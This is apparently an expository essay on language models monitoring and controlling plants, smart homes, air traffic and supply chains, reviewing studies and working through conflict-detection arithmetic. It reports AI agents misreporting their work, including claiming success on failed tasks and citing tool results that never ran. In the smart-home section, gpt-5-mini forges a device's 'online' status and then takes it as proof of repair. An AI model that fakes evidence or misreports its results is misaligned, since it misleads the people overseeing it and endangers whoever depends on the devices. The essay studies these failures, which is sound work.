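Sometimes a sensor drops out and the model fills in the missing reading with a typical value, as it did with the weather over San Francisco Bay. The theory from Kalai and colleagues explains why training leads to this. Initial training pushes a model's probabilities to match the frequencies in its training text, because rescaling probabilities that were too high or too low overall would improve the training score. When such a model can't tell which of many plausible answers is right, it has to spread its probability among them, and most of them are wrong.

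Later training could teach a model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold and penalizing wrong answers, but this needs care in a plant because typical values are usually right. Suppose a pressure is normal 95% of the time and its sensor fails. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing "normal" earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model trained to maximize its score will guess "normal" and be wrong whenever the pressure is abnormal. At a threshold of 99%, the same guess loses four points on average, so the threshold has to reflect how much harm a missed abnormality would do.

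*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how twelve language models, all old by now, plan household tasks for a robot when objects needed for the task are missing. Each model received a task and a list of the objects in the room. In the hardest version, the researchers replaced every object with those from an unrelated scene, so the right response was to make no plan. The share of mentioned objects that weren't there rose from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from zero to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models could also plan badly without inventing objects. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, some turned on the shower.

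The software around a model can make its picture of the plant false. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 mostly older models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the model reported results from a tool that had never run. The main cause was that models sometimes wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the surrounding program accepted the answer without running the request.

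Gurram also secretly changed one detail of the first request, for example asking for the weather in Manchester when the model had asked for London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A model that receives a plausible reading from the wrong sensor will often use it.

Current models make a related error when they judge their own results. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra operate robot arms on 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The models had cameras and decided when they were finished. They often declared success despite visible failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false claims of success in 75.8% of failed runs on a set of everyday app tasks, counting only agents that announce when they are done. The share ranged from 13% to 89% across models.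 A claim that the card is in the slot describes the state of the plant, and a model needs to look at the slot again to support it.

### A power cut in a smart home

Several of these errors appeared in a single closed-loop test by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*. They connected nine models to Home Assistant, a widely used program for running a smart home. The devices were simulated and included a car charger, heating, a fridge and medical equipment. Each model had more than 90 tools and had to prepare for a power cut, manage stored energy during it and restore the house afterwards.

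All devices went offline together. When power returned, each came back after a random delay, and some were switched off, reset, on the wrong setting or unreachable. The model had ten minutes and 30 steps to return everything to its earlier state, critical devices first. The researchers ran 15 random variations with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and no warning, under two prompts, for 810 runs in total. One prompt told the model to restore the home as a grid operator restores a network. The other was a longer version written by GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser.

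| Model | Device status correct during the cut | Faults repaired, original prompt | Faults repaired, GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| gemma-4-31b | 84% | 82% | 85% |
| gpt-5-mini | 99% | 81% | 89% |
| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 70% | 76% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86% | 56% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75% | 37% | 4% |
| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 67% | 30% | 23% |
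| gpt-5-nano | 39% | 20% | 13% |

The status figures are for the original prompt. A model small enough to run on a home computer repaired 94% of the faults. The longer prompt did not reliably improve repairs, and with six of the models it left more charge in the car battery but met less of the critical demand. For qwen3.8-27b, the share met fell from 84% to 62%.

In the logs, the agents' pictures of the house became false in different ways. Several agents took a device's earlier state from a report they had written themselves and did not check the device's history. In one run, gpt-oss-120b relied on its own notes and left the car charger off, calling this "the intended pre-outage condition". With the GEPA prompt, deepseek-v4.1-flash kept applying a rule against charging during a power cut after the cut had ended. In another run, gpt-oss-120b reported that it had no tool for changing the charging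 rate, although it had one. Some errors had more to do with judgement, such as when gpt-oss-20b switched off a fridge that the system listed as critical.

In the most troubling case, a television plug stayed unreachable after the power came back. gpt-5-mini set the plug's status to "online" by sending a message over the network that devices use to report their condition. It later read that status and took it as confirmation that the plug was working. The status would have read "online" whether or not the plug worked, so it had a ratio of 1, like the lamp at Three Mile Island, though the lamp at least showed that a signal had gone out. The false status also misled every other program in the house that relied on it, which would be serious for a breathing machine or a security camera.

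gpt-5-mini had reported device status correctly 99% of the time during the power cut, so a high average was no protection. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez do not count how often agents faked a status or trusted outdated notes, and all the test runs took place in one simulated house. Nor do they explain whether a faked status could count as a repair, since their score compares each device's state with its state before the cut. The case proves that a capable agent can do this, and leaves open how often it would.

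### Keeping the picture true

Taking fresh readings before every action addresses the problem of outdated values, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that software should fetch these readings without waiting for the model to ask. For programming agents, *StateMirror* (2026) also identifies the assumptions behind a proposed action, checks each one against the real environment and warns of any that are false. In a plant, such a program might confirm that a pump is running before the model opens the valve behind it.

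Fresh readings take time. Bai and colleagues allowed eight seconds for each model reply, based on measurements of three leading models. Some of their interfaces let the model write a short program that could read the sensors and adjust its movements without another reply, so frequent checks took much less time. But re-reading doesn't help if the sensor is stuck or the agent wrote the value itself.

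A separate state estimator can track the plant's state so that the model doesn't have to. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from the warehouse logs, where GPT-5.6 Sol went from 9 to 40 correct answers once a program had worked out the current state. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine runs the Bayes filter outside the model and shows the model only the resulting probabilities. In two small test problems, this improved the results and made the decisions more consistent. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model never sees the raw history, and the filter needs information about how the plant behaves and how often its sensors err. The filter also can't assign a probability to a state that its designers left out, such as birds on the runway at Hayward, and the raw history hidden from the model could contain the only evidence of that state.

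The estimator should report its uncertainty to the model. If it reports a valve with a 16% chance of being open as "shut", the model gets no sign that the valve needs another check. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains a separate model to describe the state as a list of claims, each with a phrase for how likely it is. But even a perfect description does not guarantee a safe action. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave their models an accurate table of every lock, it did not bring the same benefit as the models' own reasoning.

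Labels that record where and when each value originated are easy to add, but their effect varies by model. Numbering the lock announcements by their place in the sequence cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves after a file became locked from 26 to 13 out of 75, but changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. Guo and colleagues added a plain reminder of the current value just before the question. This raised one small Qwen model's accuracy from 16% to 99%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 42% to 65%.

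The model may ignore a label in its prompt, so labels are likely to do more good where other software enforces them. A program could accept only measured values, not values the agent had written, as confirmation that an action worked. Under that rule, "online" would not have counted as evidence about the television plug. Any automatic check on the agent's commands would need the same rule, or it would use the same false record.

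## Detecting a real conflict

An accurate picture of the plant contains positions and speeds, but a person or a program still has to predict conflicts from them. For two aircraft, the calculation is short.

### How a conventional detector works

Take two aircraft at the same altitude. Let r be the position of the second relative to the first, and v its velocity relative to the first. If both hold their course and speed, the relative position after time t is r + vt. The square of its length is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², which is smallest when

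t = −(r·v) / |v|²

Here r·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching components. At time t, the aircraft are |r + vt| apart. If t is negative, they are already moving apart and their present distance is the smallest it will be. The route planner in *Solution space path planning* (2026) can run this check against every other aircraft and counts a distance below five nautical miles as a conflict.

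Suppose aircraft A is at the origin, flying east at 480 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles east and 30 south of it, flying north at 420 knots. With east as the first component, r = (40, −30) and v = (−480, 420), so

r·v = 40 × (−480) + (−30) × 420 = −31,800

|v|² = 480² + 420² = 406,800

t = 31,800 ÷ 406,800 = 0.078 hours, or 4.7 minutes

At that moment r + vt is about (2.5, 2.8), so the aircraft pass 3.8 miles apart. They are now 50 miles apart, and they will be closer than the five-mile minimum for about 37 seconds.

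A detector of this kind usually reports a conflict only if the breach begins within a set look-ahead time. For A and B it begins in 4.4 minutes, so a detector with a five-minute look-ahead reports it now, while one with a two-minute look-ahead does not report it yet. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, studied how errors in position and velocity affect such detectors on small drones. When a breach was due to begin at the look-ahead limit, the chance of detecting it fell below one half. The detector can still detect the breach later, because it repeats the calculation as the aircraft approach.

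A bigger weakness is the assumption that both aircraft will keep flying straight. The detector misses a conflict that a planned turn will create, and it can raise a false alarm about an aircraft about to turn away. Rahman and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on an aircraft's planned velocity. Mallard, the system in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), goes further and simulates every aircraft's plan. It also flags pairs that would come too close if controllers lost radio contact with all the aircraft in the sector.

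### Why a language model may miss it

Nothing in the description of A and B sounds dangerous. They conflict when B starts 30 miles south, but if B starts 28 miles south, they pass 5.3 miles apart and there is no conflict. A language model receives almost the same text in both cases, but the correct answers are opposite.

It also gives the wrong answer to check the distance between the aircraft only when each one reaches the crossing point, though this shortcut seems sensible. The two paths cross 40 miles east of A's starting point. B gets there after 4.3 minutes, when A still has 5.7 miles to go. A gets there after 5 minutes, when B is 5 miles past. Both distances satisfy the minimum, so the aircraft appear to be safe, but they are closest between those two moments.

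The work also grows quickly with traffic. n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten aircraft form 45 pairs and thirty form 435. A program checks them all in a fraction of a second. A language model without such a program has to write out hundreds of calculations or guess which pairs it can ignore.

*AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) measured how models perform as the number of pairs of aircraft grows. The models had to write practice scenarios for trainee controllers, choosing a route, a starting time and one of two speeds for each aircraft. No two aircraft were to come within about 20 nautical miles of each other. A program then simulated each scenario and counted the pairs that did. The figures below are averages over ten invented sectors.

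| Aircraft | 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 6 | 45 | 190 | 435 |
| Too close, random choices | 0.4 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 28.4 |
| Too close, GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.0 |
| Too close, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Too close, GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random choices, about 6.5% of aircraft pairs came too close at every traffic level, so the count rose in proportion to the number of pairs. GPT-4.1's count rose faster than that, from 0.9% of pairs with ten aircraft to 3.7% with thirty. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any traffic level, so heavy traffic alone does not make a strong reasoning model fail.

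Each bad pair resembles a missed conflict, because the prompt told the models to check their own scenarios. The test has no equivalent of a false alarm, since the models never had to judge whether a given pair was safe. The test was also easier than detection because the models could spread the aircraft out, and because the aircraft moved in steps between points 20 miles apart, so checking a pair meant comparing two lists of points. The models had at least 35,000 tokens for each answer. Generating 35,000 tokens at 100 a second would take almost six minutes, and A and B have less than five minutes.

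*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Traffic Control Systems at Urban Intersections* (Masri, Ashqar and Elhenawy, 2024) tested whether models could detect conflicts between vehicles approaching a four-way junction, given each vehicle's lane, speed, distance and destination. With four vehicles, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task missed 203 of 1,000 conflicts and raised false alarms in 170 of 1,000 safe scenes. With eight vehicles, the misses rose to 324 and the false alarms to 255. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini was barely more accurate than chance, at 54% with four vehicles and 51% with eight.

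Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4o-mini. But the correct answers came from a Python program that compared paths and arrival times, so even a perfect score would only have matched software the researchers already had. The trained model's explanations weren't reliable either. In one printed example, it justified an alarm by saying that a vehicle was "already entering the intersection", although the input placed that vehicle 208 metres away, about ten seconds at its speed.

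Using images did not solve the problem. In *Visual Reasoning at Urban Intersections* (2025), the same three researchers trained the larger GPT-4o on sets of three drone images taken half a second apart. It missed 22 of 70 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms in 70 safe scenes. With a shorter prompt that left out the junction's layout and priority rules, it missed 42 conflicts and raised 4 false alarms. Three traffic experts rated its explanations 8.99 out of 10 on average, but apparently only for scenes it had classified correctly, so the rating is not evidence about the 22 conflicts it missed.

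### Dangers that pilots put into words

Language models do much better when the danger is in the text. At an airport without a control tower, pilots announce their positions and intentions on a shared radio frequency. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could review these calls after the flights. The researchers built 100 scenarios for Half Moon Bay in California, used six as worked examples in the prompts, and tested the models on the other 94, of which 63 contained a danger and 31 did not. GPT-4o wrote the radio calls from a list of events, and people with flying experience checked them. Six models then read the calls and a weather report, without tracking data, and labelled each scenario "nominal" or "danger".

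| Model | Dangers missed, of 63 | False alarms, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |

These results use the best of six prompting methods for each model, chosen on the same scenarios, so they somewhat overstate performance. Darrell and colleagues chose the best runs by overall F1 score, which ranks Mistral, with nine missed dangers, above GPT-5.4, with none. That ranking may be wrong because F1 does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. The prompt also included an instruction to report anything that deserved even a caution, which may explain some of GPT-5.4's false alarms.

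Small changes in the prompt could make a model miss most dangers. Mistral missed nine dangers when it reasoned step by step without worked examples. Its published scores imply that it caught only 3 of the 63 dangers after six examples were added. Darrell and colleagues examined individual answers from a three-label version of the test and found that Mistral often identified the hazard correctly in its reasoning but left it out of the final label.

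The wording of the scenarios probably explains much of the models' good results. In Darrell and colleagues' sample scenario, one pilot announces a "traffic conflict on final" and the other reports a "near midair". No one has said anything like that about A and B. The best accuracy fell from 97% to 83% when the models also had to distinguish imminent collisions from problems the pilots could still resolve.

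Reading such calls is still useful because a geometric detector can't do it. A pilot who announces a turn gives information that a straight-line prediction lacks. A language model could extract the new heading and pass it to the detector, but its errors in understanding radio instructions would then affect the calculation.

### Reading the data or calling a detector

A language model can call a detector that returns a list of pairs with the time and distance of each closest approach, so the model doesn't have to calculate these from raw coordinates. The model must still accept the detector's output as correct, and *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) found that models often don't.

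Kim tested seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard benchmark. The models read a numerical summary of 52 variables and decided whether the plant was normal or had one of five faults. They were right in 64.7% of cases on average when working alone, and in 77.4% when Kim also gave them the answer of a simple statistical detector. The detector alone was right in 83.3% of cases, so an operator would have done better to use it without the language models.

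Most of the loss came from models not following correct advice from the detector. In 295 cases the detector was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and in 140 of these the model's final answer was still wrong. In another 99 cases the detector was wrong and the model's first answer was right, and the model switched to a wrong answer in only 15.

The detector's own serious weakness was false alarms. It reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, but gave the wrong answer in only 11 of the 125 runs with a fault. The models often helped by rejecting the false alarms. Someone who always knew whether to believe the detector or the model would have scored 92.8%, but Kim found no prompt that came close. Telling the models to weigh both sources cut harmful changes of answer from 15 to 6, but raised rejected corrections from 140 to 161. Reminding the models of their first answer brought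 these figures to 0 and 215.

Some of this may be due to the set-up. The prompt described the detector's answer as prior information rather than physical evidence, which could have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim also chose the detector because it made enough mistakes to study. A closest-approach calculation with good radar data should be wrong far less often, and a model would then have even less reason to overrule it. It seems safer to send the detector's alarms straight to the operator and let the model add alarms but not remove any.

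It may be worth having software do even a simple subtraction. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of the same simulated plant when something went wrong. Conventional alarms and a check every two hours triggered the model. In one scenario, the target for the product's composition dropped from 54% to 40%. The report given to the model listed the target beside the measured value, yet Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When software added the difference to the report, the model corrected the composition in all three runs. Claude can subtract 40 from 54, so it presumably did not recognise that there was anything to calculate.

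Alhazmi's results also show both kinds of error in a closed loop. Claude Sonnet 5 at its high reasoning setting kept the plant running in all 15 runs that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown. But across four model configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention. Almost all of these interventions were harmless, but one, by GLM-5.2, caused a shutdown by disturbing a plant that would have settled by itself.

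A model's confidence in its own action is a poor substitute for a separate conflict detector. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests collision warning signals for agents that follow written directions through buildings. It rates each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe step, so 0.5 is chance. For collisions at places where the agent had not already got stuck, signals from the agents' own outputs scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while signals from simple depth-camera geometry scored between 0.71 and 0.85.

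*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) leaves detection entirely to rules. One rule issues a warning if there is something on the runway and an aircraft is eight seconds or less away. The language model may reword the warning but can't affect whether it is issued. In simulated runway conflicts, the first warning came on average 7.7 seconds after the conflict began, and transcribing a radio call took 5.9 seconds. The design is sensible, but its reliability is unknown because Garib and colleagues don't report how many conflicts the rules missed or how many false alarms they raised.

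### When real conflicts are rare

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a conflict, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of conflicts and 95% of safe situations. In 100,000 situations, it catches 95 of the 100 conflicts and raises false alarms in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

An alarm multiplies the odds of a real conflict by 19, just as a reading from the flow sensor on the valve does, but here the odds start at 1 to 999. A second alarm from an independent detector would raise the probability to 27%. Asking the same model again about the same data would raise it much less, because the model would tend to repeat its mistakes.

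This problem is hard to see in tests where half the cases are conflicts. In the drone-image test, 48 of GPT-4o's 58 alarms (83%) were real. If only one scene in 1,000 contained a conflict, and the model's rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, about 0.5% of its alarms would be real. For GPT-5.4 at Half Moon Bay, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 86% to 0.3%. The three models that raised no false alarms might do far better, but 31 routine scenarios are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of several per cent.

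For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 95% of conflicts can raise a false alarm in only about one in 1,000 safe situations. This is harder to achieve in air traffic because there are so many pairs of aircraft to judge. With thirty aircraft, a 5% false-alarm rate per pair would produce about 22 false alarms on every radar sweep.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with conditions that are less rare. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model (not a chatbot) that uses patients' measurements and clinical notes to predict deterioration within 24 hours. Deterioration followed in 2.8% of cases. At the chosen threshold, the model raised false alarms in only 2.3% of the cases without deterioration, but it still produced about three false alerts for every true one. It also missed 73% of the cases that did deteriorate.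 A lower threshold would catch more of them but produce more false alerts.

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm for sepsis, which is a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first test or treatment, it was 0.47, no better than chance. The alarm seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

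The Half Moon Bay test could reward the same thing, because a model that reports danger after a pilot has called out a "near midair" gets full credit. An alarm four minutes before A and B are closest leaves time to turn one of them. Twenty seconds before, they are already closer than the five-mile minimum or about to be, but a count of correct labels would give both alarms the same credit.

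## From a correct diagnosis to a correct action

Aircraft A and B will pass 3.8 nautical miles apart if nobody intervenes, and they need five. B, the northbound aircraft, is due at the crossing point 43 seconds before A. Slowing B by 40 knots would use up most of that lead and cut the miss distance to 1.3 miles, though the instruction sounds prudent. Speeding B up by 60 knots would lengthen the lead and widen the miss distance to 7.1 miles, if the aircraft can fly that fast.

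### Choosing the manoeuvre

These figures come from the closest-approach formula, with B's new speed in place of the old one. If B flies north at *s* knots, the formula reduces to

miss distance = |40 × *s* − 30 × 480| ÷ √(480² + *s*²)

The numerator is zero when *s* is 360, because B would then reach the crossing at the same moment as A. B now flies at 420 knots, so slowing slightly would move it towards the worst possible speed. To pass a safe distance behind A, it would have to slow to about 290 knots, and an airliner at cruising altitude can't normally fly that slowly.

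Now suppose that a third aircraft, C, is eight miles ahead of B on the same track, at the same altitude and speed.

| Change to B's speed | Miss distance from A (nautical miles) | Smallest gap to C by then (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| 40 knots slower | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 140 knots slower | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 30 knots faster | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 60 knots faster | 7.1 | 3.6 |

Speeding B up by 60 knots resolves the conflict with A but creates one with C. An increase of 30 knots keeps B clear of both, provided that B slows down again within six minutes. B also has to speed up soon, because the same increase three minutes later would leave A and B only 4.4 miles apart. The calculation assumes that B changes speed instantly, so the real margins are smaller.

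Detecting a conflict requires one prediction, of what happens if nobody acts, while resolving it requires a prediction for every option. Each option must also be within the aircraft's capabilities, the right size, correctly timed and harmless to other traffic. A program can quickly test hundreds of speeds against the formula. A language model that answers from the wording alone has little basis for choosing, because "reduce speed" sounds careful regardless of which aircraft is due at the crossing first.

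### Language models that resolve traffic conflicts

Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, connected GPT-4o to the air traffic simulator BlueSky, where it came close to a perfect score at resolving conflicts. In each of the 120 scenarios, two, three or four aircraft would collide unless somebody intervened. One tool listed the conflicts, so GPT-4o did not have to detect them, and another passed its heading and altitude commands to the simulator. After each command, the model could call the first tool again to check whether the conflict was resolved.

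Some versions could also search a library of notes on earlier conflicts and the commands that had helped. Others divided the work among a planner, an executor and a verifier, each a language model.

| Set-up | Resolved, of 120 | Separation lost | Collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three roles | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 62 | 45 | 13 |
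| Llama 3 70B with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B, three roles | 115 | 3 | 2 |

The conflict tool probably explains much of the score of 119 out of 120, because it gave the models a chance to correct a bad command before the aircraft met. Each scenario also had at most four aircraft, so a manoeuvre could endanger few others. Andriuškevičius and Sun do not state which scenarios the notes in the library came from. If some came from the 120 test scenarios, the score overstates how well the models performed.

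The agents sometimes wrongly predicted what a command would do. One agent told an aircraft to descend to 22,800 feet when a second aircraft was level at 22,500 and a third was descending to 23,000, even though the prompt had stated the required vertical separation. In another scenario, the planner sent two aircraft up to 36,200 feet at once. It justified each climb by naming aircraft that the climb would avoid, but never mentioned the other climbing aircraft. Agents also misjudged timing, and a verifier sometimes replaced a plan that would have worked if the verifier had watched the traffic a little longer.

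Two years later, Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models outside the control loop and using them to screen recordings, draft routine transmissions and support training simulators. The nine models they tested had neither a traffic picture nor a conflict tool, so their poor scores don't contradict the 2024 result. Together, the studies suggest that a language model's success at resolving conflicts depends heavily on the software it works with.

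Training on the task also helps. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* trained a small model, Qwen-Math-7B, to choose whether a delivery drone should accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate. The correct answers came from hand-written if-then rules. On situations the model had not seen, its accuracy rose from 27% to 88%. Part of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the original 27% was below the 33% expected from random guessing, and the model had only ten tokens to name its choice.

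The closed-loop results are better evidence. In three simulated scenarios, ten drones controlled by the model shared the airspace with others controlled by the rules. Training cut near-collisions per run from 3.5 to 1.0 in the first scenario, from 3.4 to 1.9 in the second and from 4.0 to 1.9 in the third. Even so, only 52% to 77% of the model's drones finished without a near-collision. The researchers did not report how the rules would have done by themselves, which matters because a model that imitates the rules perfectly can only equal them. Speed was another limit. The untrained model took about 0.2 seconds per drone, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of drones, so with ten of them the faster type could fly 90 metres between decisions.

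### Searching for a manoeuvre and simulating it

Mallard, the system described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, resolves conflicts without a language model. It simulates the next hour, takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing, level or descending, the angle between their headings and their relative speeds. Each class has a ranked list of remedies drawn from controllers' practice. Mallard inserts the first remedy into the aircraft's plans and simulates the entire airspace again, including variations in wind and slow responses from pilots.

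If the new simulation contains another conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that too, up to three levels deep. If it can't, it undoes the last change and tries the next remedy. With aircraft A, B and C, the simulation would show that speeding B up by 60 knots brings it too close to C, and Mallard would reject that change before anyone issued an instruction. To keep the search from looping, Mallard may not reverse a manoeuvre until the danger that prompted it has passed. It also ties instructions to the aircraft's positions, for example turning one of them once the two are five miles apart, so a plan still works if the aircraft arrive a little early or late.

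Mallard's design deals directly with side effects and timing, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. Its developers report walkthroughs with British controllers and early tests on simplified scenarios, but give no success rate. The system assumes airspace with fixed parallel lanes, which greatly reduces the number of options. When the search fails, it falls back on conservative vertical separation, and the published algorithm returns that fallback without simulating it first.

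A language model could still be used in such a system. The drone researchers mention earlier work in which a conventional solver computes the possible manoeuvres and the model only filters or ranks them according to the controller's preferences. The model can then choose an inefficient manoeuvre, but not one that the solver hasn't checked.

### Scoring the diagnosis and the action separately

When a simulated flight goes wrong, the score alone does not show whether the model misread the traffic or read it correctly and chose badly. The second case is an example of the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the correct diagnosis but takes the wrong action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) scores diagnosis and action separately in a supply-chain test. Failures in this test cost money rather than endanger people, but it has the noisy measurements and slow-acting remedies found in many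 industrial plants.

The model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. It cannot directly observe six conditions: customer demand, the health of a supplier, the freight market, congestion at the port, the quality of each batch and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week it sees only symptoms, such as the waiting time for a berth or the number of ships passing through the canal. Some symptoms are designed to mislead. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high, and the first week of a real canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm.

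The model then writes a diagnosis and places an order. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. A model that identifies trouble early can therefore prevent shortages cheaply. Its orders don't affect the hidden conditions, so Deb and Krishnan could test every model on the same sequence of shocks.

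They compared each model with two programs. The simpler one ignores all the symptoms and every week orders enough to bring its stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed level of about 93 units. The better one receives exactly the symptoms the model receives. It runs a Bayes filter for each hidden condition, draws about 200 possible futures from the resulting probabilities, tries a short list of actions in each future and takes the one that is cheapest on average. The comparison between a model and the two programs is

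skill = (cost of simple program − cost of model) ÷ (cost of simple program − cost of better program)

A model scores 0 for skill if it does no better than the simple program, and 1 if it equals the better program. In one run, the simple program spent $9,101, the better program spent $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore spent $562 less than the simple program, while the better program spent $2,169 less, which gives the model a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

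| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Cheaper than simple program | Ran short, diagnosed weeks | Ran short, undiagnosed weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 runs | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 runs | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 runs | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 runs | 26% | 11% |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek's average somewhat understates its typical performance. Its median skill was 0.15 and it beat the simple program in most runs, so some very expensive runs must have lowered the average.

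The models sometimes ordered too little and sometimes too much. In one run, Claude correctly diagnosed congestion at the port and stopped ordering by sea. Two weeks after its stock ran out, it again ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units were already on their way, but those units were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. The better program kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew goods in and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already in transit and only about 20 were selling each week. Its skill for that run was −1.45.

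GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in its rate, though it mentioned the spikes in its notes. Claude did too much in its nine worst runs, where its air freight alone cost more than the amount by which it trailed the simple program. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Claude was mostly overspending on real problems.

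Every model ran short of stock more often in the weeks it had diagnosed correctly than in those it had not. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, because a bad week is both easier to notice and harder to get through. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The shortage rates therefore show that a correct diagnosis did not guarantee enough stock, but they don't measure how often a model ignored its own diagnosis.

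Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control and not at estimating the state, but their evidence that state estimation is not the problem is weaker than it looks. The detection score counts the real problems a model named but does not penalize false alarms, so a model that named all six conditions every week would score 100%. False diagnoses could therefore have caused some of the overreaction by Grok and DeepSeek. Naming a problem also does not show that a model can estimate how long it will last. The better program had the exact probabilities for how long problems last, while the language models had only a description in words, so poor forecasting may account for some of their shortfall.

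A safety engineer might also rank the models differently. The skill score counts a costly precaution as a failure, but in a reactor it may be the right choice. The published rates imply that, across all weeks with a hidden problem, diagnosed or not, DeepSeek ran short of stock in about 21%, Grok in 22%, GPT-5.4 in 23% and Claude in 30%. If running short were treated as breaching a safety limit, DeepSeek and Grok, the two models with the worst skill scores, would rank slightly ahead of the others.

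### From belief to action inside a model

Three studies from 2026 looked inside models for the point where a correct belief fails to affect the model's action. All three used probes, simple formulas that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's internal activations.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, May 2026) examined three open-weight models playing games with hidden information. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions and had to infer its opponent's fixed strategy from past rounds. The researchers used a probe to read the model's estimate of that strategy, then calculated which action would have the highest payoff if the estimate were right. Choosing actions this way would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96%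 of the possible improvement.

Some details of the experiment make the result less surprising. A model's estimate of a fixed strategy is close to a tally of the opponent's past moves, and the researchers found that a simple formula applied directly to the text of the game was nearly as accurate as the probe. In the paper's example game, one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so the player needed no belief about the opponent to choose it. The player still chose the other action in two of the three rounds shown. The prompt also required a single letter with no explanation, so the model had no room to reason in writing.

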